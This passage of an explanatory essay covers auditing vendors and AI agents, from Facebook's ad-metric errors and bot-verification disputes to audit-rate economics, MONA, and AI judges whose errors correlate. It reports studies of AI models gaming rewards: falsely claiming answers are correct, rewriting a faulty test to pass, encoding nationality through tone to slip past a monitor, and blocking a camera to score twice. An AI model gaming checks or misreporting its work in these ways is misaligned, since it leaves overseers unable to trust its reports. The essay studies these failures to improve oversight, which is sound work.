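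Self-interest can't explain this error, because the error made Facebook's ads look weaker than they were. But Facebook also controlled the disclosure and the compensation. It waited about eleven weeks after fixing the code to tell advertisers, saying it had needed time to assess the damage. It decided which advertisers had been "meaningfully affected" and how much ad credit each would get. One advertiser that had spent millions of dollars on Facebook ads received tens of thousands in credit. At one large agency, the credits came to about 0.5% of affected clients' yearly budgets, according to Marketing Dive.

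A more serious claim, which remains an allegation, became public in August 2025. Samujjal Purkayastha, a former product manager at Facebook's parent company, Meta, had brought a case before a London employment tribunal. According to PPC Land, he says an internal review in early 2024 found that Meta had inflated the return on its Shops ads by 17% to 19%. These ads promoted products that people could buy inside Facebook and Instagram. Meta allegedly counted shipping fees and taxes as sales revenue for these ads but not for its other ads. An order for $100 of shoes with $8 of shipping and $10 of tax would count as $118. Purkayastha also alleges that Meta subsidized the ads' bids, and that without the inflation his team would have missed its main target.

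Mumbrella's *‘A crack in the wall’: Meta accused of inflating Shops ad performance* reports that Meta calls the allegations about its advertising "without merit". An Australian consultant told Mumbrella that shopping software may have automatically passed the full amount to Meta, but he thought the decision to count it was still Meta's. In *Mr S Purkayastha v Facebook UK Limited & others* (2025), the London Central Employment Tribunal dismissed Purkayastha's application for interim relief, which would have restored him to his job while the case continued. It did not rule on the ad figures, and no final decision seems to have appeared since.

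Facebook disclosed the video and experiment errors itself, and the Shops allegation came from a former employee. No advertiser seems to have found any of these problems by checking its own records.

### Whether outside checkers do better

Many advertisers pay firms such as DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science (IAS) to check that their ads reach people rather than bots, which are automated programs that load web pages. An industry body, the Media Rating Council, sets standards for counting and accredits companies that meet them. Google's *Media Rating Council (MRC) accredited metrics* explains that accreditation covers only particular metrics, in some environments and ad formats. A company can be accredited for following the standard even if the standard doesn't measure what advertisers want. The council's rule for display ads resembles the one-second rule in Google's app campaigns, so a view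 can count even if nobody noticed the ad.

On March 28, 2025, the research company Adalytics published a report on ads shown to known bots, including some that openly identify themselves. It covered millions of ad views between 2019 and 2025. AdExchanger's *Adalytics* reports that a tool IAS provides to publishers labelled known bots as human 16% of the time. For bots from one security service that try to pass as human, the figure was 77%. Adalytics had no comparable figures for DoubleVerify, but a publisher told AdExchanger that DoubleVerify had labelled the same service's bots as human 21% of the time on its sites.

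These percentages don't measure wasted money. If 2,000 of 100,000 ad views come from known bots and the checker mislabels 16% of them, 320 views slip through, or 0.3% of the total. More importantly, showing an ad to a bot doesn't always mean charging for it. A checker can filter out bots before the advertiser bids, or it can find them after the ad has appeared and remove them from the bill. The firms' replies relied mainly on this distinction:

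- DoubleVerify said it had correctly identified the bots in every example it received before publication, and that it removes such views from the billable count.
- Google said that it sometimes lets an ad appear to a bot on purpose, for instance to avoid alerting criminals that it has detected them, and that the buyer may never pay.
- IAS called the methods behind the claims flawed.
- The Media Rating Council said that Adalytics had looked only at filtering before the bid, according to MediaPost's *MRC Rebuts Sensational 'Fraud' Report*.

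AdExchanger also found it unclear whether advertisers had paid for the views in question. But the replies don't fully answer the complaint, because advertisers pay separately for filtering before the bid. Even with a refund for the bot views, an advertiser who bought that filter has still paid for one that missed obvious bots. The checkers may not be entirely to blame, because the easiest sign of a declared bot is the name its browser sends to a website, and the software that places bids doesn't always pass this name on.

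DoubleVerify sued Adalytics, alleging among other things that at least 62 of the report's 115 screenshots of ads had no apparent connection to its customers. On April 27, 2026, a federal judge in Maryland let most of the suit proceed, including claims of false advertising and defamation. The legal commentary *despite some skepticism, court mostly allows adtech vendor's disparagement claims against competitor* (2026) notes that the judge found some of DoubleVerify's arguments less than compelling. At this stage, a court decides only whether the claims are plausible, so the ruling doesn't establish which company is right about the bots.

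### Who pays the checker and who controls the data

Everyone in this dispute has a financial interest in it. Advertisers pay the verification firms a small fee per thousand ad views, which adds up to millions of dollars a year for some advertisers. Publishers, whose income depends on those views, also buy the firms' tools. Adalytics sells a competing service, and DoubleVerify's *Statement on Adalytics’ GIVT Report* (2025) accuses it of using such reports as marketing. A buyer therefore can't treat either side as neutral, though these interests don't show that anyone's figures are false.

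The buyer may not want a strict verification firm either. Jay Friedman, who runs the advertising agency Goodway Group, told AdExchanger that advertisers pay these firms to absolve them of risk. A marketing manager who learns that a tenth of last year's budget went to bots has to explain this to her boss. If the firm misses the bots, her figures look better and she can point to its certificate. A company could avoid this by having its finance department choose the firm and paying the same fee whatever the firm finds.

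Independence also depends on where the data come from. Adalytics' *Responses to inquiries with the Media Rating Council on TrueView* publishes an email from a council official about outside firms' reports on some of Google's video ads. The official wrote that the council labels this work as independent calculation and reporting and does not consider it "direct independent measurement". The outside firms do their own calculations using data they did not collect.

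An auditor who redid every sum from Facebook's list of purchases would not have caught its error in 2019, because the missing purchases weren't on the list. To find them, someone would have had to compare the list with the advertisers' own sales. The shop that sells running shoes is in a better position because it processes the payments. It can draw up the random groups for its experiment and count the orders itself, so its vendor never needs to handle the results.

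### How often to audit

A buyer who can't check every claim can check a random sample and penalize false ones. The standard answer to how large the sample must be comes from the economist Gary Becker, who argued in 1968 that people break a rule when the gain exceeds the punishment they expect.

Suppose a vendor gains g by billing for a case that it knows its agent didn't solve. The buyer audits a random share a of the cases, and an audit of a false claim detects it with probability d. A vendor whose false claim is detected must return g and pay a penalty F. Its expected profit from the false claim is

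(1 − a·d)g − a·d·F = g − a·d(g + F),

so cheating doesn't pay when

a·d > g / (g + F).

If g is $1 and F is $19, the right-hand side is 1/20, or 5%. A buyer whose audits always detect a false claim must check more than 5% of cases. If audits detect only half of the false claims (d = 0.5), the buyer must check more than 10%. If they detect none (d = 0), the left-hand side is zero and no amount of auditing is enough. The table gives the share of cases the buyer must exceed for other penalties.

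| Penalty | All false claims detected | Half detected | One in 20 detected | None detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
| $1 | 50% | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
| $19 | 5% | 10% | Impossible | Impossible |
| $99 | 1% | 2% | 20% | Impossible |

A company can audit less often if the penalty for a false claim is larger. Suppose an audit costs $6 and catches a false claim half the time. The broadband company, which pays for 7,000 cases a month under Fin's rule, would spend about $4,200 a month on audits with a $19 penalty and $840 with a $99 penalty. Raising the penalty doesn't help, however, if audits can't tell true claims from false ones.

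The detection rate, d, depends on what the auditor does. An auditor who only reads the transcript can't tell whether a silent customer's internet came back on, but one who phones her usually can. No audit of a single order can show whether the shop's agent caused it, so d is zero and the shop needs a holdout instead. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) emphasizes that random audits deter an agent only if proof of a violation survives until someone looks.

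Vendors often don't know which of their claims are false, so deterring false claims takes more auditing. Of the broadband company's 5,000 silent customers, 30% had given up. If the vendor can't tell which ones, each case it bills has only a 30% chance of being false, and the required value of a·d rises from 5% to 5%/0.3, or about 17%. With d at 0.5, the company would have to audit a third of these cases. The vendor would then do better not to bill for silence at all, even though its agent had helped 70% of the silent customers. This might still be a good result if it led the vendor to find out more, such as by asking customers the next day whether their internet works.

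Audits can also punish honest vendors by mistake. Suppose an auditor wrongly rejects 5% of true claims and detects half of the false ones. If the buyer audits just enough to deter cheating, an honest vendor loses about 10% of its revenue. The average loss is the same with a $19 penalty and 10% of cases audited as with a $99 penalty and 2% audited. With the larger penalty, mistakes are rarer but each one costs more, which a small vendor might not survive. Only more accurate audits can reduce the average loss.

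### Audits during training

Developers can audit a model in the same way during training, by checking some of its answers and penalizing false ones. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes an experiment in which language models answered questions and reported whether their own answers were correct. When audits were infrequent, the models learned to report that they were correct regardless of the truth, as the formula predicts when a·d is too low. Nobody had told them to lie, but they made some false reports by chance and training reinforced the behavior.

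An audit can also fail because it can check only one kind of answer. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a model judges whether a program contains a bug. If it reports a bug, it must supply an input that makes the program fail, which a test can confirm. If it says the program is correct, tests might reveal a bug but can't prove that there is none. Training therefore rewards a false "correct" for every faulty program whose bug the tests miss. For those programs the chance of detection, d, is zero, and running the same tests more often wouldn't help. An honest attempt to show the bug earns a reward only if the model finds an input that triggers it, so a model that is bad at finding bugs loses little reward by falsely answering "correct".

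A modest number of audits may be enough when audits can distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) trained a model to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules, using an automatic checker that accepted correct answers and certain wrong ones equally. After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. A training method that audited every accepted answer raised the share of correct answers to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter of accepted answers raised it to 95.2%. This task is an easy case for audits because the rules fully determine the right answer.

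In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether large penalties can replace frequent audits in training. They trained a small model to score highly on a flawed reward model. In random audits, they replaced the flawed score with one from better reward models and subtracted a fine if the flawed score had been much too high. In three of the conditions, the audit rate times the fine equalled 1, so Becker's theory predicts equal deterrence. Two other AI models then judged how often the trained model's answers were better than its answers before this training.

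| Audit rate | Fine | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| No audits | None | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5% | 20 | 70.8% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |
| 5% | None | 68.0% |

Rare audits with severe fines barely improved on no audits at all. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the noise that a rare, large fine adds to training. The algorithm learns by comparing eight answers to the same prompt. With a 2% audit rate, only 15% of these groups contain an audited answer, compared with 83% at a 20% rate, so the model gets a few large corrections instead of many small ones. These models had only 1 to 2 billion parameters, and larger ones might respond differently. The result also may not apply to contracts, because a vendor's managers can read about a $99 penalty and change their behaviour before anyone pays it, while a model in training learns from the fines it receives.

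Wang and colleagues also compared random audits with audits of the answers that looked most suspicious. The two were about equally effective per audit. Under targeted audits, slightly more answers than expected fell just below the threshold for triggering an audit, as though the model were learning the threshold. Chance could explain the difference from random audits, which have no threshold to learn. Still, a buyer who always audits the largest bills gives vendors a reason to keep their bills slightly smaller.

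### When other agents see the cheat

Becker's condition applies to each decision to cheat separately, but agents that work in teams can learn from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test. An agent could honestly report the fault or submit a correct program that failed the test, or it could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test required.

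In one experiment, an AI reviewer read 172 cheats and rejected all but one. A different agent then saw each cheat and its verdict in the team's records, and 59 of these 172 agents (34%) also cheated. This figure alone doesn't show that seeing a rejected cheat causes cheating, because the agents all used GPT-5.6 Luna, whose cheating rate without a cheat to copy varied greatly with the instructions. With an empty team record, it cheated in 4 of 68 cases (6%). In the first round of another experiment, 33% of agents cheated, but their instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, which in effect told them there would be no further audit.

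Experiments that changed only the recorded verdict on a teammate's cheat provide clearer evidence. When the record showed the cheat as accepted, 96% of agents copied it. This fell to 68% when an added line stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the teammate. Vaid suggests that agents took from the record both permission to cheat and working code, which an honest solution to these problems could never provide. The agents also faced no penalty themselves, though they might have inferred one from their teammate's.

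Warnings worked much better before a cheat had been accepted. With one unlabelled cheat in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated, but only 12 of 80 did after an honest teammate had posted a warning. Once a cheat had been accepted, 82% cheated despite a warning. A firm should therefore finish its checks before it accepts the work, and Vaid recommends hidden tests for this. Removing rejected cheats from the records that other agents read might also help, but nobody has tested this yet.

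These rates depend heavily on the model and the setting. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. A separate randomized experiment, *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), found no clear evidence that cheating spread among the agents it studied. But it was unlikely to detect any spread, because agents posted messages in only 9 of the 140 teams that included a cheating teammate. Some agents in those teams did describe cheating as "the team norm".

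### Delayed payment and clawbacks

A clawback takes back a payment when later evidence shows that the vendor didn't earn it. On its own, it gives a vendor little reason to be honest. F is zero in the formula, so a vendor caught making a false claim only returns the dollar it wasn't owed, and it profits from every false claim the buyer misses. When Wang and colleagues audited a model at a 5% rate without fines, it improved only slightly, from 66.6% to 68.0%. With fines, it reached 70.8% at the same audit rate.

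Clawbacks also work poorly when the seller decides how much to return, as Facebook did with its ad credits. In the dispute over bots, a buyer told AdExchanger they weren't sure how accurate DoubleVerify's billing clawbacks were. The contract should therefore specify who decides the amount, on what evidence and within what period.

Delaying part of the payment can raise d by giving evidence time to arrive. A customer whose internet fails again within a month will probably call, and a buyer that pays after 30 days can count that call. Holding money back also ensures that the vendor can pay penalties. Suppose the broadband company pays about $7,000 a month and always holds back 20% of the last three months' bills, or $4,200. It audits 10% of the 7,000 cases and, on average, detects half of the 150 unsolved cases in that sample. Returning the $1 fee and paying a $19 penalty for each of these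 75 cases would cost the vendor $1,500, which the reserve covers.

Delaying payment makes an honest vendor wait for its money, and the vendor may charge more to make up for it. The delay also can't raise the detection rate above zero when no later evidence will come, as with the shop's commission.

Clawbacks also do not reverse the effects of rewards on an AI agent's training. If a vendor's agent earned rewards in January for cases that turn out in March to be unsolved, the vendor can return the money, but training has already made the agent more likely to repeat the behavior that earned them. The developer would have to retrain the agent on the corrected results or wait for those results before training it.

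## Judging an agent's reasons, and using AI to do the judging

A developer can base an agent's reward on results only if those results eventually become known. The owner of the shoe shop will never learn whether opening more stores would have worked better than the ten-year plan to build her own brand. Under process approval, a reviewer rewards a step if it looks sensible before the agent takes it, regardless of the outcome.

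People already trust a lot of work on this basis. In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Stuhlmüller and Byun of the research organisation Ought give the example of the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers expected it to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, not because they had seen similar telescopes succeed.

Stuhlmüller and Byun describe two ways to train an AI business adviser. A developer could reward its decisions on hiring or product launches by the returns that follow, so that it learns to do what looks good in hindsight. The developer could instead train it to imitate decisions that look good in advance to a supervisor who has evaluated them thoroughly with AI tools. The second method works even when nobody can observe the outcome, and it gives the adviser no outcome measure to game.

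They also expect firms to be tempted to return to training on outcomes. A firm that tracks an overall performance metric can almost always raise it by training the whole system on that metric, but the individual steps then stop making sense on their own. In image recognition and language processing, systems trained this way replaced more structured ones because they worked much better. One reader of Ought's post objected that people have limited time to supervise AI and might do better to spend it specifying the outcome more carefully. That is a good objection for password resets, but it doesn't help the shop owner, who can't observe the outcome she has specified.

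### How MONA works

Approving each step is not enough if the developer still trains the agent on the total reward. An agent can then learn a first step that looks harmless and pays off only because of what it does later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, propose a way to remove that incentive. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and the method works as follows:

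1. The agent takes one step, such as changing a web page.
2. A reviewer rates how useful the step seems for the rest of the task, without seeing where it leads.
3. Training makes the step more or less probable according to this rating and any immediate reward.
4. The agent takes its next step, and nothing it earns from then on counts toward the earlier one.

At step i, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest expected value of

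rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T,

where each r is the reward for one step and T is the last step. (Developers often give later rewards less weight.) MONA favours the action with the highest

rᵢ + Aᵢ,

where Aᵢ is the reviewer's approval. Concern for the future therefore comes only from the reviewer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to influence later rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the reviewer's opinion of the current step.

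MONA therefore helps only with cheating that takes at least two steps, none of which would earn the high reward alone. It would not stop a chatbot from learning to flatter people, because a chatbot can do that in a single answer.

### A discount or a countdown clock

Suppose the shop trains an agent to sell last season's shoes. On Monday the agent can offer a 10% discount or put up a clock that counts down to the end of a sale on Sunday. On Sunday it can end the offer or restart the clock, which makes the deadline false. A reviewer rates both decisions out of 10, but doesn't notice what is wrong with restarting the clock. At the end of the month, the shop also gives the agent one point for each $1,000 of profit.

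| Plan | Monday's approval | Sunday's approval | Points for profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount, then end it | 7 | 8 | 4 | 19 |
| Clock, then end the sale | 6 | 8 | 3 | 17 |
| Clock, then restart it | 6 | 8 | 7 | 21 |

Ordinary training on the total teaches the agent to put up a clock so that it can restart the clock later. Under MONA, the agent compares only Monday's scores, 7 for the discount and 6 for the clock, so it chooses the discount and never has a clock to restart. The reviewer's scores have prevented a trick she didn't notice. If she had noticed it and given the restart a 1, the total for the clock plan would have fallen to 14, and ordinary training would have avoided it too.

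The protection has limits. If she had slightly preferred the clock on Monday, MONA would have trained the agent to put it up, and nothing in her Sunday ratings would have discouraged a restart. The agent could also propose a clock that restarts for every visitor, which is misleading in a single step, and MONA would discourage that only if she recognised the trick.

### What the experiments found

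Farquhar and colleagues built three test environments in which an agent could cheat over several steps. In their main comparison, they gave both training methods the same feedback, so the methods differed only in whether later rewards counted toward earlier steps.

In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earned rewards for writing correct tests, even if they didn't cover the whole problem, and for passing them. Ordinary training taught it to write very easy tests and programs that did little more than pass them. It earned a high reward but did badly on tests the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA earned a lower reward but did better on the held-back tests. The researchers had told the model to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement, which makes the setting less realistic.

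The second environment involved loan applications. The model summarised each application without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. After ordinary training the model scored almost perfectly, although a monitor rarely found any mention of nationality. The model had learned to convey nationality through its tone. It wrote a favourable summary for a Welsh teacher who earned slightly more than she spent, but warned of an extremely low margin for an otherwise identical English teacher. With MONA the model scored about 70%, the most it could score without using nationality.

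The third was a grid in which an agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, so an agent that blocked the camera could score twice. An agent trained with MONA pushed in one box and stopped. Agents that took more future steps into account learned to block the camera.

MONA lost some measured reward in all three environments. In the first, the lost reward was worthless. In the second, ignoring nationality lowered accuracy by about 30 percentage points, which would have been a real loss to a lender who cared only about returns. A firm using MONA could also miss good plans that its reviewers don't understand. Google DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, once played a brilliant move that top players first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have had great difficulty learning such a move.

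Another experiment showed that this protection is easily lost. Instead of asking a reviewer to rate each loan summary, the researchers let a fixed copy of the model decide and used its decision as the approval. The agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone led the copy to use nationality in its decisions.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore prefer foresight to the hindsight ratings that worked well in Liang's simulated shop. Hindsight ratings expose a false claim about a television. MONA addresses a different problem by removing the reward for setting up a trick that the later rating would miss.

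### A later test with imperfect approval

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) studied the grid with the camera again. In the original team's released data, a neural network cheated in 91.5% of games after ordinary training and in none after training with MONA. These figures confirm what the team reported, but Heath did not rerun that experiment at full length.

In the new part of the work, Heath replaced perfect approval with simple statistical models trained to predict whether an action would lead to cheating or to the intended result. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it achieved the intended result in only 11.9% of games, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly ran each condition once. An agent that usually fails at a task has little opportunity to cheat at it,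 so these results don't show whether MONA still prevents cheating when its reviewer makes mistakes.

### Whether reviewers, agents and firms will cooperate

MONA relies on reviewers who can recognise a good plan. Farquhar and colleagues argue that judging a plan is usually easier than devising one. They also prove that if approval correctly measures how well an expert would do after each step, the agent will do at least as well as the expert. A marketing manager's opinion of a ten-year strategy is much less reliable than the proof assumes. The shop could test her judgement by scoring her forecasts, though the scores would provide little evidence about the plans it doesn't adopt.

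Reviewers must also not start approving plans merely because they sound good. An agent may explain its step before the reviewer rates it. This helps the reviewer understand the step, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that it can make single-step cheating more likely. In Wen's experiments, training models on human approval led people to accept more wrong answers.

The reviewer's standards may drift too. If she sees each month's sales and notices that clocks sell shoes, she may start to rate clocks more highly, and her approval would then depend on outcomes again. But a reviewer who never learned from results would never improve. One compromise would be to let her learn from returns and complaints, or from experiments on other campaigns, without showing her this agent's sales figures.

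The hardest condition to meet may be that firms accept lower measured returns. In the example, MONA costs the shop $3,000 of recorded profit a month, and nobody can show the owner what she gained. If she chose between two vendors by profit, she would hire the one whose agent restarts the clock.

Farquhar, Lindner and Shah answered readers' questions about this in a blog post also titled *MONA*. One reader asked why AI companies had not already adopted the method if it worked. Shah, who works at one, declined to speculate about most of the reasons, but said that there was not much serious reward hacking at the time and that developers probably shouldn't use MONA yet. The paper also advises against training current systems with it. That advice dates from 2025, before Phan and colleagues found leading agents cheating on a large share of their tasks, so the case for using MONA despite its drawbacks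 is stronger now. Chatbot developers already do something similar when they train on ratings of single answers. Training agents this way on long tasks would be a larger change, because they now earn rewards for the final result.

### How accurate AI judges are

If an agent takes 50 steps per task and a person spends $6 worth of time reviewing each one, process approval costs $300 per task. Developers therefore often have a language model judge the agent's work against a list of criteria called a rubric.

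Judges do very well when they are given the correct answer. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) gave a judge the correct answers to factual questions and compared its verdicts with a person's. The judge and the person agreed on 98% to 100% of the models' answers, depending on the type of question. The judge only has to recognise whether two answers mean the same thing.

AI judges are less reliable when they have no complete answer to compare against. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a study of a university's policy chatbot, had GPT-5.4 score answers from 0 to 2 with the relevant policy text available. GPT-5.4 and human raters gave similar average scores for sticking to that text (1.67 and 1.63), but GPT-5.4's average for correctness was higher (1.44 compared with 1.24). They agreed much less on individual answers than these averages suggest. Kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance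 and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.40 for sticking to the text and 0.14 for correctness. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) also found that a language model's grades on a Polish legal exam differed substantially from those of the official examiners.

Accuracy also depends on the kind of judgement. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time on one standard set of comparisons, but averaged 71% on another, which concerned safety. A buyer who read only the first result would expect too much from an AI judge of marketing plans, for which there may be no answer key.

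### When the judges make the same mistakes

A buyer might hope to fix this by asking several judges and trusting their agreement, but their errors overlap. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, the group carries about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Hossain and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from small open models, which makes them worth about 3.5. Among the three leading models it was 0.56, which makes them worth only 1.4. A majority vote of these three was right 93.3% of the time on the first set of comparisons, barely better than the 92% that they averaged individually.

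The three models also made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would by chance. If two judges are each wrong 8% of the time, chance would make both wrong in 0.64% of cases. At 7.7 times that rate, both would be wrong in about 5% of cases, so when one was wrong, the other would be wrong too about 60% of the time.

If an agent's honest mistakes overlap with a judge's as much as two leading judges' mistakes overlap with each other, a judge that is right 92% of the time will still miss about 60% of those mistakes. This is an inference, because the experiment compared judges with judges. But its measurements support Catalini's theoretical worry that similar systems miss the same errors, and a buyer who uses AI judges for random audits should assume a much lower detection rate than the judge's overall accuracy suggests.

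Choosing a judge from another company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors, but in a newer study, leading models from different companies were about as similar as models from one company (0.42 compared with 0.40). *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, so the problem may grow as agents and judges improve. Even a different type of judge may make similar errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the errors of language models and specialised decision models were correlated, even when it used each vendor's higher-tier model.

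Leading models and small open models shared few errors with each other (0.07). Combining both kinds produced the most independent information, but the combined group's majority was right only 91.5% of the time on the first set of comparisons because the small models were often wrong. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring judges' accuracy and shared mistakes on a small set of cases with trusted answers before relying on their votes.

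### When the judge's score becomes the reward

A judge's errors can do little harm when it only reports on an agent but matter more when its score is used to train the agent. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a judge's biases, such as a preference for long answers or for answers that claim to be good, become part of the reward. Training can then raise the score by exploiting these biases instead of improving the agent's work.

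*QUBRIC* (2026) reports a mild case. The researchers trained a model with three judges in turn, with about equally good results. But one judge, a version of Claude Sonnet, gave longer answers higher scores, and the model trained on those scores hit the maximum length more often.

*Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) shows that if a judge gives every attempt at a problem the same score, it has no effect on how training ranks them. If a judge of marketing plans called every plan "strong", the agent would learn from profit alone.

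Training on judges' scores can still improve a model. In *RubricArmor* (2026), training on rubric scores for 2,000 user queries improved three small models on two standard benchmarks, regardless of which of several methods was used to write the rubrics. Both benchmarks also use language-model judges, so part of the improvement could come from preferences that the training and benchmark judges share.

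*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) points out that the training judge's score is bound to rise and proves little by itself. The researchers therefore used two outside judges to score the model's answers, giving them a reference answer but not the rubric. The model scored about 0.01 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than a model whose training had rewarded only its document searches. The outside scores are better evidence than the training score, but judges with overlapping errors can reward the same flaws.

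### What the judge can see

A judge is most useful when it has information that the agent could not have written. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), the judge sees the document that contains the answer, while the model in training sees only the question. The judge can therefore compare a fluent but invented answer with the document and find the conflict. The design is promising, but the researchers had not yet measured how well the judge agreed with people, so its accuracy is unknown.

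A judge that only rereads the agent's account can still find contradictions and bad arithmetic, and fatigue doesn't affect it. But like Zendesk's checker, it can't tell from a transcript whether anyone issued a promised refund. A more capable judge would not solve this. It could use its general knowledge to question a claim, but an agent built on a similar model has much the same knowledge and gaps.

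The difference is easy to see in a report that the shop's marketing agent might write about its countdown clock.

| The agent's claim | What a judge can check in the report | What outside access adds |
|---|---|---|
| "The sale ended on Sunday" | Whether the report contradicts itself | An archived copy of Monday's page shows whether the clock restarted |
| "Customers were happy" | Whether the quoted comments sound happy | Complaints and returns show what the agent left out |
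| "The clock added $7,000 of profit" | Whether the sums are right | Payment records confirm the sales, but only a holdout shows how many the clock caused |

Outside records help only if the agent can't change them or choose which ones the judge sees. In the programming experiment, the model's program passed its tests, but the model had written those tests.

What the firm asks the judge also matters. Farquhar and colleagues warn that a reviewer who relies on a better predictor can approve a trick by mistake. If the shop asks an AI judge whether the clock will raise profit, the judge may correctly answer yes because it predicts that the agent will keep restarting the clock. The shop should instead ask whether the owner would approve of the plan if she understood how it worked.

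### Critics and debate

A critic is a model assigned to find flaws in another model's work. It can make a human reviewer much more effective when a flaw is hard to find but easy to confirm. Suppose the marketing agent submits a 40-page plan and the reviewer has ten minutes. She would probably miss a line on page 31 that restarts the clock every Sunday, but if a critic quotes it, she can check it in seconds. Invented flaws would waste her time, so the firm should reward the critic only for flaws she can confirm.

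In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person or another model decides between them. Readers of the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues proposed using debates to produce MONA's approval. In one version, a person compares two possible next steps while the debaters point out problems, such as a step that only rephrases an earlier one. The person favours steps she can follow, even if the alternative is a correct leap that she can't follow. A judge model learns to imitate her decisions, because no person could read every step.

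Another reader objected that training would teach the agent to produce steps that impress the judge and accomplish nothing. Shah replied that a fairly weak agent would still be useful. If the reviewer mistakenly approved a click on a restaurant's menu instead of its booking page, she could approve going back at the next step. He also suggested letting her see the immediate result of each click, which would prevent many such mistakes at little risk. These answers are less reassuring when the agent understands marketing better than the reviewer, because she may not notice the mistake by the next step.

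Debate helps most when the dispute depends on something the judge can check, such as whether the clock restarts. It helps much less when both debaters overlook the same point, since neither will raise it. If the owner asks whether she should have opened more stores, two debaters can give her better arguments on both sides, but neither can show her the profits of stores she never opened. Training them to win such debates would mainly reward persuasiveness.
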